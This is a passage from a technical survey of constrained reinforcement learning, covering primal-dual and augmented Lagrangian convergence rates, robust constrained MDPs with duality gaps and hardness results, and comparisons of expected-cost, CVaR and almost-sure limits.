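Squaring helps only when the error is already small. With γ = 0.99 the factor in front is 99, so the bound guarantees progress only for errors below about 0.01. The algorithm therefore first solves the problem at the initial Lagrange multiplier to high accuracy, which takes only on the order of ln(1/ε) steps. It then takes K steps per multiplier and needs about 1/ε^(2 + 3/2^K) gradient evaluations in total. For K = 1 this is 1/ε^3.5, compared with a proven rate of 1/ε⁵ without the accurate start. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs 10 million evaluations for K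 = 1, about 320,000 for K = 2 and 56,000 for K = 3. An exact solution at every multiplier would reduce this to 10,000, so most of the benefit comes from the first few extra steps.

### The augmented Lagrangian

Entropy regularisation changes the problem slightly in order to solve it. The augmented Lagrangian avoids this by subtracting a penalty that vanishes at the solution, (ρ/2)(V_c(π) − d)². In the original two-action problem, with its limit of 1/2, the agent then maximises

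p − λ(p − 1/2) − (ρ/2)(p − 1/2)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = 1/2 + (1 − λ)/ρ, as long as this lies between 0 and 1. At the optimal multiplier, λ = 1, the only maximiser is p = 1/2. Similarly, in any CMDP with a binding limit, no policy has a Lagrangian above R(d) at the optimal multiplier, so a policy reaches R(d) after the penalty only if its cost is exactly d and its reward is R(d).

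Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, alternate between maximising this function and raising λ by half of ρ times the excess cost. With ρ = 4 and λ = 0 at the start, p is 0.75, then 0.625, then 0.5625, and the excess keeps halving. (For an inequality, the method switches the penalty off when the cost is more than λ/ρ below the limit, so as not to punish safe policies.)

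The maximisation is harder than before because the penalty depends on the square of an expected cost. The gradient is the same as in an MDP where the cost has weight λ + ρ(V_c(π) − d), but this weight depends on the policy, so no fixed reward function describes the problem and the usual MDP solvers don't apply. Lu and colleagues instead use gradient ascent, and therefore rely on gradient domination. Their method needs about 1/ε² multiplier updates and 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations in total.

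### Optimistic updates

A learner can also damp the oscillation without changing the objective, by anticipating the other variable's next move. An optimistic method assumes that the gradient will change by as much as it did last time, so it uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In the two-action problem,

p ← p + η[2(1 − λ) − (1 − λ_previous)],

λ ← λ + η[2(p − 1/2) − (p_previous − 1/2)].

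When λ is rising, p starts to respond before λ reaches 1. An optimistic step multiplies the distance from the solution by about 1 − η²/2, whereas a basic gradient step multiplies it by about 1 + η²/2. With η = 0.1, one turn around the solution still takes about 62 steps, but the distance shrinks by 27% per turn instead of growing by 37%.

*ReLOAD* applied this idea to CMDPs in 2023 and proved convergence, but did not state a rate. Ding and colleagues prove that a related method converges in a number of steps that grows only as the square of log(1/ε). Their proof assumes coverage and that all optimal policies spend the same share of time in each state. The guaranteed rate also depends on an unspecified constant of the problem and on the cube of the smallest starting-state probability, so convergence could be extremely slow in a large problem.

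In their small experiment, the optimistic method hardly oscillated and earned the highest reward of the four methods. The regularised method oscillated at first, then settled at a slightly lower reward. Both final policies stayed within the limit, but the basic primal-dual method's final policy violated it.

### Keeping the multiplier running

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues let the policy keep switching during deployment. They add the multiplier λ to the agent's observations. During training, the agent sees many randomly chosen values of λ and learns the best response to each. During deployment, the usual multiplier updates continue, and the agent uses the response it learned for the current λ.

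Suppose the choice in the two-action problem repeats forever, with a limit of 1/2 on the long-run average cost. The agent learns to take the risky action when the multiplier λ is below 1 and the safe one when it is above 1. With a step size of 0.3, each risky action raises λ by 0.15 and each safe one lowers it by 0.15. Starting from λ = 0, the agent takes seven risky actions and then alternates between safe and risky. Alternating requires memory, which λ provides. The long-run average reward and cost are both 1/2 on every run, without the agent choosing actions at random.

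In general, the long-run averages meet every limit with probability 1, and the expected long-run reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where η is the multiplier's step size and B bounds the difference between any single cost and its limit. In the example, B is 1/2, so the loss is at most 0.0375. Besides Slater's condition, the theorem assumes that the agent has learned the best response to every value of the multiplier and that the costs it observes between updates are unbiased estimates of the current policy's average cost.

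This guarantee covers trajectories. If the multiplier is frozen, the agent either always or never takes the risky action, so anyone testing the system has to keep the multiplier running. The guarantee also holds only in the long run. A smaller step size reduces the possible loss of reward but lengthens the initial burst of risky actions, from seven to 67 when η = 0.03. Starting λ close to 1 would avoid the burst, but the designer would have to know the right value in advance.

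Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also tested the method in a continuous version of their monitoring problem, with four regions that needed at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time. All 100 test runs, each 200,000 steps long, met the four requirements.

Yu and colleagues let the agent observe its accumulated violation instead of a multiplier. The penalty for a further unit of cost is zero while the total is within the limit, then rises in proportion to the accumulated violation up to a cap. The agent takes this rule into account when it plans, whereas Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train it as if the current multiplier would never change. For average-reward problems with finitely many states, Yu and colleagues prove that both the lost reward and the violation grow only as √T over T steps. However, they measure both in a way that lets good steps cancel bad ones.

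### Comparing the guarantees

The table gives the number of gradient evaluations needed to reach a final policy whose reward is within ε of optimal and which violates the limits by at most ε, ignoring logarithmic factors except in the second row. All the results assume finitely many states and actions, exact gradients and Slater's condition. Müller and colleagues' method uses the same two kinds of regularisation as Ding and colleagues'. The figures for Müller and colleagues' method and for a 2024 method by Montenegro and colleagues come from the comparison in Lu and colleagues' October paper.

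| Method | Gradient evaluations | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | 1/ε⁶ | One limit; every action keeps a minimum probability |
| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | log²(1/ε) | One limit; coverage; unique optimal shares of time; unknown constant |
| Müller and colleagues | 1/ε¹⁰ | Finite horizon |
| Montenegro and colleagues | 1/ε² | Coverage; constants that may be unbounded |
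| Lu and colleagues, May | 1/ε⁶ | Coverage; nearly exact maximisation at each multiplier |
| Lu and colleagues, October, one step per price | 1/ε^3.5 | Accurate start at the first price |
| Lu and colleagues, October, K steps per price | 1/ε^(2 + 3/2^K) | Accurate start at the first price |

The methods with the fastest rates in the table may not be the best, because an unknown constant can outweigh any power of ε. Among the single-loop methods that don't need coverage and have no such constants, the best rate so far is 1/ε^3.5. The October paper also lists Ding and colleagues' regularised method as needing coverage, but they say it doesn't, and their theorem assumes only Slater's condition.

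Exact gradients are available only when the environment is known. Tran and colleagues study an agent that has to explore. It adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried, so that it keeps trying them until its estimates improve. On tabular problems, their method needs about 1/ε⁶ episodes, compared with 1/ε¹⁴ for the method of Müller and colleagues. Most of the improvement comes from the proof. Müller and colleagues let the cap on the multiplier grow as ε shrinks, which forces τ down to the order of ε², while Tran and colleagues keep the cap fixed and can use a τ of order ε.

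In general, any method needs at least about 1/ε² episodes, which leaves a large gap to the 1/ε⁶ in the bound of Tran and colleagues. Their bound also grows as the 16th power of the number of steps per episode when the policy class adds no error. For ten steps and ε = 0.1, these two factors alone multiply to 10²². This is a worst-case bound, and on a small synthetic problem their regularised method settled down within 15,000 policy updates.

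### Replacing tables with features

Most applications have too many states for a table with an entry for each one. The usual first alternative is a log-linear policy, which describes each state-action pair by a list of features and gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. The theorems for log-linear policies require features that can almost perfectly represent the action values of every policy that arises in training.

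In their October paper, Lu and colleagues need the largest error in any action value to be of order ε⁴, which is 0.0001 for ε = 0.1. They compare this favourably with the ε⁸ that Ding and colleagues need, but the ε⁸ refers to an average squared error, so the typical error may also be of order ε⁴. For the augmented Lagrangian method, the October paper lists a requirement of ε¹⁶. At ε = 0.1 that is 10⁻¹⁶, about the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic.

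Tran and colleagues set no threshold on the policy's approximation error, but their final guarantee weakens as the error grows. The bound contains the cube root of the error, multiplied by H^(5/3) for H steps per episode. With ten steps and a Slater margin of 1, an error of 10⁻⁸ adds 0.1 to the bound, ignoring constants. They also assume either that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in known features, or that a chosen class of functions can represent every value the algorithm has to estimate.

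These errors vanish if every state-action pair has its own feature, but that is equivalent to using a table. A designer with a few hundred features for a problem with millions of states has no practical way to check that the error is small enough.

Some results for more general policies assume that every change of parameters changes the action probabilities by at least some minimum amount, a condition called Fisher non-degeneracy. The condition fails even for the logistic policy in the two-action problem, because the sensitivity of the action probability p to the parameter is p(1 − p), which approaches zero as the policy becomes deterministic.

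### Limiting violations during learning

The strong violation measures the harm an agent causes while learning, which a good final policy doesn't undo. Müller and colleagues' method needs about 1/ε¹⁴ episodes to reach an error of ε, so its strong violation after T episodes is of order T^(13/14), or about T^0.93.

Stradi and colleagues reduce this to √T, for both strong violation and strong regret, with a multiplier that takes only two values. The multiplier is zero when the estimated cost of the current policy is within the limit. Otherwise it is (H + 1)/ξ, where ξ is the largest margin by which a policy can meet all the limits. In the two-action problem H is 1 and ξ is 1/2, so the multiplier is 0 or 4. The agent in effect maximises an objective that equals p up to the limit and p − 4(p − 1/2) = 2 − 3p beyond it, and this objective has a single peak at p = 1/2. The method is an extreme version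 of Szepesvári's advice to update the multiplier quickly. The algorithm estimates the cost as the lowest value consistent with its data, so it may exceed the limit while the estimate is still uncertain.

The method requires the designer to know ξ, and it doesn't guarantee a good final policy, because the last episode could be one of the rare bad ones.

Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, bound the strong violation and show that the final policy converges. They use entropy and multiplier regularisation, and tighten the limit by a margin that shrinks roughly as t^(−1/6) over episodes t. Earlier methods chose margins whose sum offset the sum of the violations, which works only if slack in some episodes can cancel violations in others. Zuo and colleagues make each episode's margin at least as large as the error they expect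 in that episode. After an initial period, the policy therefore stays within the original limit, and the total strong violation grows at most logarithmically with T.

This reduces the agent's reward, giving strong regret of order T^(5/6). Ignoring constants, that is 100,000 after a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for regret of order √T.

The near-constant violation may also be very large. In the early episodes, the margin can be so wide that no policy satisfies the tightened limit, and the proof uses the worst possible violation for those episodes. The bound on their number contains the ninth power of the horizon, which is about two million for a horizon of five steps. Zuo and colleagues found the theoretical margin too conservative, so they multiplied it by 10⁻⁵ in their experiments with 20 states. The algorithm kept violations near zero, but the theorem doesn't cover the smaller margin.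 When they removed the regularisation, the oscillations came back.

### What it means to find the optimum

Gradient methods can thus avoid the basic method's oscillation and find a single, nearly optimal constrained policy. The proofs apply when the agent has exact gradients or explores enough to estimate them well, and the policy is a table or a log-linear function of nearly perfect features. They don't cover neural networks that learn their own features.

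The agent must also observe the costs of its actions, and these must be the costs the designer cares about. Every theorem compares the final policy with the best policy for the stated costs and limits in a single, unchanging environment.

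## When the environment itself is uncertain

Designers rarely know the transition probabilities exactly. Road friction changes with the weather, and a simulator only approximates the car that engineers will build. A policy that just meets its limit in one environment may exceed it in a slightly different one. In a robust constrained problem, the designer therefore specifies a set of possible transition models, called the uncertainty set, and looks for a policy that does well in the worst case. If V_r(π, P) and V_c(π, P) are the expected reward and cost of policy π under model P, the problem is to

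maximise min_P V_r(π, P) subject to max_P V_c(π, P) ≤ d.

The worst model for reward may differ from the worst model for cost, so the robust problem can be more pessimistic than any single model in its set. Suppose the risky action in the two-action problem works with probability q, between 1/2 and 1, and has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 only when it works. An agent that takes it with probability p has a worst-case reward of p/2, at q = 1/2, and a worst-case cost of p, at q = 1. The best robust policy is still p = 1/2, with a guaranteed reward of 1/4 and a worst-case cost of 1/2. No single model gives both values, because reward and cost are equal in every model.

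Much depends on whether the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the worst case can combine any possible transition for one state-action pair with any possible transition for another. A set with only two models, "dry everywhere" and "icy everywhere", is not rectangular, because it excludes a road that is icy in some places and dry in others. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that in rectangular problems without cost limits, some stationary policy is optimal from every starting state and dynamic programming can find it.

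### Why the duality proof fails

With a single model, a policy's occupancy measure determines both its reward and its cost. If the worst-case models for reward and cost differ, the policy has a different occupancy measure in each, and no single MDP describes the Lagrangian.

The averaging step also fails, because turning an average of occupancy measures back into a stationary policy requires the transition probabilities. A policy that reproduces the average under one model may not reproduce it under another.

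*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, by Ma, Chen and colleagues, gives an example with two states. The agent starts in s₀, where it can wait or try to move to s₁. An attempt fails with an unknown probability p between 1/4 and 3/4. From s₁, the agent always returns to s₀ on the next step. Each step in s₀ earns a reward of 1, and the discounted time in s₁ must be at least ρ. Assigning a cost of −1 to each step in s₁ turns this requirement into a cost limit with d = −ρ. The uncertainty set is rectangular because only one state-action pair is uncertain.

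Let x be the probability of trying to move, and let γ = 1/2. The two totals are

reward = 4/(2 + x(1 − p)), time in s₁ = 2x(1 − p)/(2 + x(1 − p)).

The reward is lowest at p = 1/4, where it equals 16/(8 + 3x). The time in s₁ is lowest at p = 3/4, where it equals 2x/(8 + x). If ρ = 1/9, the agent needs x ≥ 8/17, and its best guaranteed reward is 1.7.

For the dual problem, the agent maximises

16/(8 + 3x) + λ(2x/(8 + x) − 1/9).

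As x goes from 0 to 1, this expression only rises, only falls, or falls and then rises, so its maximum is always at x = 0 or x = 1. The values there are 2 − λ/9 and 16/11 + λ/9. The larger value is smallest at λ = 27/11, where both equal 19/11, or about 1.727. The duality gap is therefore 19/11 − 1.7 = 3/110, or about 0.027. The gap is small partly because γ is small. With γ = 0.99 and a requirement to spend half the achievable time in s₁, the gap is about 3.5 and the best guaranteed reward is about 75.

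If the lower and upper values of p are equal, the gap disappears. Reward and time in s₁ then add up to 2 for every x, so the best reward is 2 − 1/9 = 17/9. At λ = 1 the Lagrangian also equals 17/9 for every x.

The paper's formulas hold for ρ up to 2/9, but its printed numbers are wrong. It sets ρ = 1 and reports a gap of 21/22, yet no policy is feasible at that value because the guaranteed time in s₁ can't exceed 2/9.

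An agent with one bit of memory can close the gap. It can toss a fair coin at the start and then either always try to move or never try. Its guaranteed time in s₁ is half of 2/9, or 1/9, which exactly meets the requirement. Its guaranteed reward is the average of 2 and 16/11, or 19/11. A stationary policy can match the coin toss under either model but not both. With x = 8/17, it matches the time in s₁ at p = 3/4 but earns only 1.7 at p = 1/4. With x = 8/19, it matches the reward, but its guaranteed time in s₁ falls to 0.1.

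Ma and colleagues note that Zhang and colleagues proved strong duality in 2024 for policies of this kind, which choose a deterministic policy at random before each run. Ma and colleagues regard this as a different problem from the usual CMDP. But the usual CMDP also allows policies with memory, and stationary policies are enough there only because they can match all the others. It seems fairer to say that robust constrained problems can require memory even when the uncertainty set is rectangular.

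### A method without multipliers

Ma and colleagues propose rectified robust policy optimisation, a method that doesn't use Lagrange multipliers. At each step, the algorithm estimates the policy's worst-case reward and its worst-case total for each constraint. If the policy violates a constraint by more than a tolerance, the next natural gradient step improves that constraint and ignores the reward. If every constraint holds within the tolerance but the reward is below that of the last accepted policy, the step improves the reward. Otherwise, the algorithm accepts the policy and makes its reward the new target. The printed pseudocode doesn't change the policy in this last case, so an implementation presumably needs an extra reward step there. The older method CRPO takes such a step whenever no constraint is violated.

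In a small grid world, the method learned a longer route that stayed safe when the floor became slippery, while CRPO, trained without uncertainty, learned the shortest route.

The theorem bounds both the loss of reward and the violation after T steps by a term of order 1/√T plus a term proportional to c, the largest difference, in total variation, between two models' probabilities for the next state. The first version of the paper omitted the second term, and Ma and colleagues added it after a public review discussion exposed an error. More training does not reduce this term, and it may be large. One step of the proof allows an error of up to 2γc/(1 − γ)³. For γ = 0.9 and c = 0.01 this is 18, although the total reward can't exceed 10.

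For small c, a designer can get a better guarantee from an ordinary CMDP. If costs lie between 0 and 1, changing the model changes the expected cost of any policy by at most κ = γc/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9 and c = 0.01, for example, κ is 0.9. The designer can therefore pick one model from the set, tighten the limit by κ and solve the resulting CMDP with the usual methods. The solution meets the original limit under every model in the set. If rewards also lie between 0 and 1, its guaranteed reward is within (1 + λ)κ of the robust optimum, where λ is the optimal multiplier for the tightened limit. This approach fails when the set is wide. In the two-state example, where c is 1/2 and κ is 1, no policy meets the tightened limit.

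### Gradients that cancel

Primal-dual methods can fail because of a duality gap, but also because gradient ascent may not maximise the Lagrangian, even for a fixed multiplier λ. In the two-state example with λ = 2.8, the Lagrangian is about 1.69 at x = 0 and 1.77 at x = 1, but it falls before it rises as x increases from 0 to 1. Gradient ascent that starts with x below about 0.14 therefore moves to x = 0 and stays there. In an ordinary MDP, gradient domination rules this out if every state has a positive starting probability.

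Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) proved in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* that this can happen with only two models, even when every state has a positive starting probability. Their example has four states and two actions, and the agent minimises one cost, the objective, while keeping another within a limit. The first model is always the worst for the objective, and the second is always the worst for the constraint.

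Suppose the agent always takes the second action. In one of the states, switching to the first action lowers the objective by one unit under the first model and raises the constraint cost by one unit under the second. With a multiplier of 1, these effects cancel. In the other states, a small shift toward the first action changes nothing, so a gradient method leaves the policy as it is.

Switching everywhere would nevertheless help. Under the first model, the agent then returns to the important state every second step and incurs one unit less cost each time, while under the second model it incurs the extra unit at most once. With γ = 0.9, the objective falls by 2.5 and the constraint cost rises by only 0.25. A slight change to the costs makes the poor policy a strict local minimum, so gradient descent returns to it from nearby policies. Kitamura and colleagues also show that the multiplier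 in their example is optimal for the dual problem for some limit on the constraint cost, so the algorithm can get stuck even with an optimal multiplier.

### The epigraph method and its erratum

To avoid adding together conflicting gradients, Kitamura and colleagues use the epigraph form. The algorithm picks a target for the objective and treats it as one more limit. It then looks for the policy that minimizes the largest excess over any limit under any model. If that excess is positive, the target was too strict and the algorithm relaxes it. Otherwise, the algorithm tightens it. Either way, the range of candidate targets halves. Each policy update follows the gradient of only the most violated limit under its worst model.

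This reformulation is correct, but the paper's main guarantee is not. The paper claimed that the search for the smallest excess had no bad local minima, so the method would find a policy within ε of optimal after about 1/ε⁴ policy evaluations. Kitamura and colleagues have since withdrawn both claims in an erratum.

The error concerns policies at which several limits or models tie for the largest excess. The proof considered the tied gradients one at a time, and each gives a direction that improves its own total. But at a tie, a policy counts as stationary if some weighted average of the gradients offers no improvement, and gradients of +1 and −1 average to zero. The cancellation that the method was meant to avoid can therefore return at a tie.

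The result on conflicting gradients and the experiments still stand, but a general theorem no longer supports the experiments. In those experiments, on random problems with five constraints and at most seven states, the epigraph method quickly found feasible policies with low costs, while the Lagrangian method sometimes found none.

### Local minima and hardness

In *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, Kitamura, Szepesvári and three others give a counterexample with two models and no cost limit. It has two ordinary states and a costly one. Under each model, one of the ordinary states is dangerous because taking the second action there leads to the costly state. The first action always leads to the dangerous state or stays in it. An agent that always takes the first action is safe under both models, and its worst-case cost of 0.1 comes only from runs that start in the costly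 state. Always taking the second action has a worst-case cost of 0.505.

The worse policy is a strict local minimum. Suppose the agent takes the first action with a small probability x in one of the ordinary states. Under the model where that state is dangerous, the cost falls by about 0.04x because the agent reaches the costly state slightly later. Under the other model, the cost rises by about 7.3x because the agent keeps leaving a safe state for a dangerous one. Small changes in both states also raise the worst-case cost, so gradient descent with small steps stays close to the bad policy. The paper also identifies an error in an earlier proof by Wang, Ho and Petrik (2023), which Kitamura and colleagues had tried to repair in 2024.

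A better algorithm may not exist, because finding a nearly optimal stationary policy is NP-hard even with finitely many models, where evaluating a policy is easy. The proof uses the 3-SAT problem, which asks whether some assignment of true or false to each variable satisfies a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". Each variable becomes a state in which the agent chooses true or false, and each clause becomes a model. Under that model, the agent first picks one of the clause's three variables, then incurs a cost forever if its choice there doesn't satisfy the clause. If the clauses are satisfiable, some policy has a worst-case cost of zero. Otherwise, every policy has a worst-case cost of at least γ³/(2(1 − γ)), which for γ = 0.9 is about 3.6 out of a maximum of 10. Even a rough approximation of the optimal worst-case cost would therefore solve 3-SAT. *Computational Hardness of Static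 Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) had also found strict local minima and NP-hardness in a simple robust problem without constraints.

With cost limits, the problem remains hard even for rectangular uncertainty sets. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* replaces the separate models with cost functions, one per clause, each highest when the agent goes to its own clause. Deciding whether some stationary policy meets all the limits is then NP-hard, although the same question can be decided quickly by linear programming when the model is known. The proof needs as many limits as clauses, so it leaves open whether rectangular problems with a single limit are hard.

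The paper proves that gradient descent does work if every state has a positive starting probability and each policy has a unique worst transition model. An ordinary CMDP has only one transition model, so the epigraph method finds a nearly optimal policy there without averaging over training. However, the bound on the number of steps contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)¹⁸, which is 10¹⁸ for γ = 0.9. A second sufficient condition covers rectangular problems without cost limits. Also without cost limits, it is still unknown whether gradient descent always succeeds when the worst case can vary independently between states but not between the actions within a state.

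## Limits on average and limits on every run

A robust policy keeps its expected cost within the limit under every model in the uncertainty set, but single runs may still exceed it. For example, the coin toss in the two-action problem meets its limit on average, but half of its runs reach twice the limit. That may be fine for electricity use, but a low average over many trips doesn't help a passenger whose own trip ends in a collision.

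### Five kinds of limit

Let C be the total cost of a run, which differs between runs, and let d be the limit. The table lists five common requirements and the largest probability p of the risky action that each allows in the two-action problem. In that problem, d is 1/2 as before, and δ and α are both 0.1.

| Limit | Requirement | Largest p |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | The average of C over all runs is at most d | 0.5 |
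| Chance constraint | C exceeds d with probability at most δ | 0.1 |
| CVaR | The average of C over the costliest share α of runs is at most d | 0.05 |
| Almost-sure | C is at most d with probability 1 | 0 |
| Anytime | The running total is at most d at every step, with probability 1 | 0 |

CVaR stands for conditional value at risk. With p = 0.05, half of the costliest 10% of runs have a cost of 1, so the average cost over that 10% is 1/2.

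The anytime constraint is the strictest. It implies the almost-sure one, because C is the final running total. If costs are never negative, the two are equivalent, since the running total can't fall back below a limit it has passed. They can differ when some costs are negative. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car, where the cost is the fuel burned and the budget is the tank's capacity. Refuelling is a negative cost, but a car that runs out of fuel halfway can't use fuel it would have bought later.

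An almost-sure limit implies a CVaR limit with the same d, and the CVaR limit implies both an expected-cost limit and a chance constraint with δ = α. For α = 10%, the average over all runs can't exceed the average over the costliest 10%, which the CVaR limit keeps at or below d. If more than 10% of runs exceeded d, the average over the costliest 10% would exceed d too, violating the CVaR limit.

Expected-cost limits and chance constraints don't imply each other. If one run in a hundred costs 10,000 and the rest cost nothing, a chance constraint with d = 5 and δ = 0.1 holds, but the expected cost is 100. In the other direction, there is only a weak guarantee, called Markov's inequality. If costs are never negative and the expected cost is at most d, then

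Pr(C ≥ kd) ≤ 1/k

for every k ≥ 1, because the runs that cost kd or more contribute at least kd · Pr(C ≥ kd) to the average. At most 10% of runs can therefore cost ten times the limit or more, but the inequality doesn't restrict how many runs exceed the limit slightly. To guarantee that C exceeds d with probability at most δ, a designer can lower the expected-cost limit from d to δd.

If costs are never negative and d is 0, any policy that meets the expected-cost limit has C = 0 with probability 1, so this limit is as strict as the almost-sure one. A designer who tolerates no damage can therefore use an ordinary CMDP, although Slater's condition fails because no policy can have an expected cost below 0.

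*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations and observes that almost-sure limits usually lead to lower rewards. The size of the reduction depends on the problem, and sometimes the stricter limit doesn't reduce the reward at all.

### An example with accumulating damage

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) compares a limit on expected cost with an almost-sure limit in a problem that repeats one decision, whether to go left or right. Going left earns a reward of 1 and causes one unit of damage, and going right ends the run. The limit on total damage is 5.

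If the limit applies to expected damage, the best stationary policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. The expected number of left moves is (5/6)/(1/6) = 5. The damage exceeds k if the agent starts with k + 1 left moves, which has probability (5/6)^(k+1). About 33% of runs exceed 5, and about 2% exceed 20. Another 17% end immediately, with no damage and no reward.

If the limit applies to every run, the agent should go left exactly five times and then right. It has to count its moves, so this policy isn't stationary. The only stationary policy that never exceeds the limit goes right immediately and earns nothing, because any positive probability of going left gives some chance of six left moves in a row.

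Both optimal policies earn 5 on average, so the stricter limit doesn't reduce expected reward here. The counting policy earns 5 every time, while the standard deviation of the other policy's reward is about 5.5. The counting policy is also optimal under the expected-damage limit. An agent with memory could therefore satisfy that limit without gambling, but under that limit it has no reason to prefer the counting policy.

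Using Markov's inequality to get similar protection would require a much stricter limit on expected damage than necessary. The inequality guarantees that at most 1% of runs have six or more units of damage only if expected damage is at most 0.06. A stationary policy meets the 1% target with an expected damage of 0.87, and the counting policy meets it with 5.

Castellano and colleagues also try a version in which a left move always earns 1 but causes damage only 60% of the time. Under the almost-sure limit, the agent counts its damage and goes left until it has taken five units. This takes at least five moves and 5/0.6 ≈ 8.3 on average. Under the expected-damage limit, the stationary agent goes left with probability 5/5.6 ≈ 0.89 and also earns 8.3 on average, but its damage exceeds 5 in a third of runs. The standard deviation of its reward is 8.8, compared with 2.4 for the agent under the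 almost-sure limit.

The stricter limit does not lower the best reward in these examples because the agent can use up its budget exactly, one unit at a time. In the two-action problem, the agent can get a reward only by incurring a cost of 1, which exceeds the limit of 1/2, so an almost-sure limit reduces the best reward from 1/2 to 0.

### Haviv's example

An expected-cost limit can also require a later choice that looks wrong to the agent when the time comes to make it. Haviv gave an example in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, and Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) analyse it in detail in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. The example begins with a fair coin toss. After heads, the process earns nothing and spends 20% of its steps in bad states. After tails, the agent reaches a state y, where it makes its only decision. Option a earns $10 per step and leads to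 bad states at most 5% of the time. Option b earns $20 per step and leads to bad states 10% of the time. The expected long-run share of bad steps must be at most 12.5%.

Option b gives an expected share of (20% + 10%)/2 = 15%, which is too high, so an agent that doesn't randomise must choose a. If the problem started at y, option b would have a share of 10%, well within the limit, and would earn twice as much as a. An agent that has reached y knows that the coin didn't land heads, yet it gives up half the income it could earn because of what would have happened after heads.

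Chong and colleagues reply that choosing a is still optimal at y, but for a different limit. The heads branch contributes 10 percentage points to the expected share of bad steps, leaving 2.5 points for the tails branch. Since tails comes up half the time, the share from y onwards can be at most 5%, and only option a meets that limit. For long-run averages, they prove more generally that a policy satisfying the usual optimality conditions with some multiplier remains optimal from every state it can reach, provided we adjust the limit there for what happens in the other branches.

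They suspect that this wouldn't satisfy Haviv, and they illustrate why with a lottery. A person wins with a small probability ε and must keep the expected share of time spent broke to at most 30%. A loser who doesn't buy a yacht leaves 10 percentage points of slack. For a winner, the adjusted limit is

0.3 + 0.1(1 − ε)/ε.

With ε = 0.01 this is 10.2. The fraction of time spent broke can't exceed 1, so the winner faces no limit. The optimal policy is to squander the money, because winning is so rare that going broke afterwards hardly changes the average.

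The theorem thus preserves Bellman's principle formally, but Haviv's objection still holds in substance. The limit that applies at y differs from the one the designer chose, and it depends on events that can no longer happen.

Haviv proposed applying the limit to the long-run average of each run, as Ross and Varadarajan had done. This stops the lottery winner from squandering the money. But in Haviv's example it leaves no feasible policy, because every run that starts with heads has a share of 20%. Requiring the expected-cost limit to hold from every state would fail there for the same reason. *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (Chang, 2023) develops a dynamic programming method for discounted problems in which the limit must hold from every state.

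Chong and colleagues end by proposing instead to limit only the consequences of the agent's decisions. In Haviv's example, the 12.5% limit would apply separately to what follows a and what follows b, but not to what follows heads. The agent would then choose b wherever the problem started. But the overall share of bad steps would be 15%, which is too high if the limit was meant to cap a shared total, such as a fleet's emissions. If it was meant to protect whoever is affected by a particular run, b is a reasonable choice. The proposal also requires the designer to separate the harm an agent can influence from the harm it can't, which is much harder with thousands of decisions than with one.

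### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Under an almost-sure limit, the agent needs to know how much of its budget is left, but nothing else about the past. Adding this number to the state turns the constrained problem into an ordinary MDP. *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes* (Piunovskiy, 2006) develops this approach for general state spaces, and *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) applies it to reinforcement learning with neural networks.

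Suppose costs are never negative. The remaining budget z starts at d, and after a step with cost c it becomes

z ← (z − c)/γ.

We divide by γ because the next step's costs count for only γ times as much, so the same allowance covers more of them. For example, an agent with γ = 0.9 and d = 1 that incurs a cost of 0.1 on the first step has a new budget of (1 − 0.1)/0.9 = 1. It can keep incurring 0.1 forever, for a discounted total of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. Without discounting, the agent subtracts each cost from its budget.

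The reward is unchanged while the remaining budget z is at least 0 and becomes minus infinity once z is negative. Any policy with a positive probability of exceeding the budget therefore has an expected reward of minus infinity. If some policy has a finite expected reward, the best policy in the new problem also solves the original one. The new problem is an ordinary MDP, so dynamic programming applies. Under mild continuity conditions, some optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the state and the remaining budget, so it doesn't need the randomization that expected-cost limits often require.

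Piunovskiy uses the method to control a small queue. A customer who arrives while the server is busy leaves, and the operator incurs a penalty. The server can work in a normal mode or in a fast mode, which is more likely to finish the job but costs e per step. Total spending on the fast mode cannot exceed d on any run. If the operator discounts the penalties but not the spending, the optimal rule is to use the fast mode whenever the server is busy and at least e remains in the budget. When the limit applies to expected spending instead, and penalties and spending have the same discount factor, many different policies can be optimal.

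Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also enlarge the state, but with the multiplier, which, unlike a remaining budget, doesn't directly show how much more cost the agent can incur. With a remaining budget, the limit is just the starting value of z, so an agent that trains with many starting values learns policies for many limits at once. Sootla and colleagues trained agents with budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100, and these agents then stayed within budgets of 40 and 80 without further training.

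The disadvantage is that each limit adds a number to the state, which makes the problem larger. In the damage example, a limit of 5 multiplies the number of states by only six. If costs can take arbitrary values, the number of possible running totals may double at every step. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that a Lagrangian method, which leaves the state unchanged, may need less data.

### Infinite and finite penalties

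A learning algorithm can't average rewards of minus infinity, so Sootla and colleagues replace the infinite penalty with a finite one. After the budget runs out, the agent receives −n on every step instead of its usual reward. They prove that the optimal value of this problem converges to that of the infinite-penalty problem as n grows.

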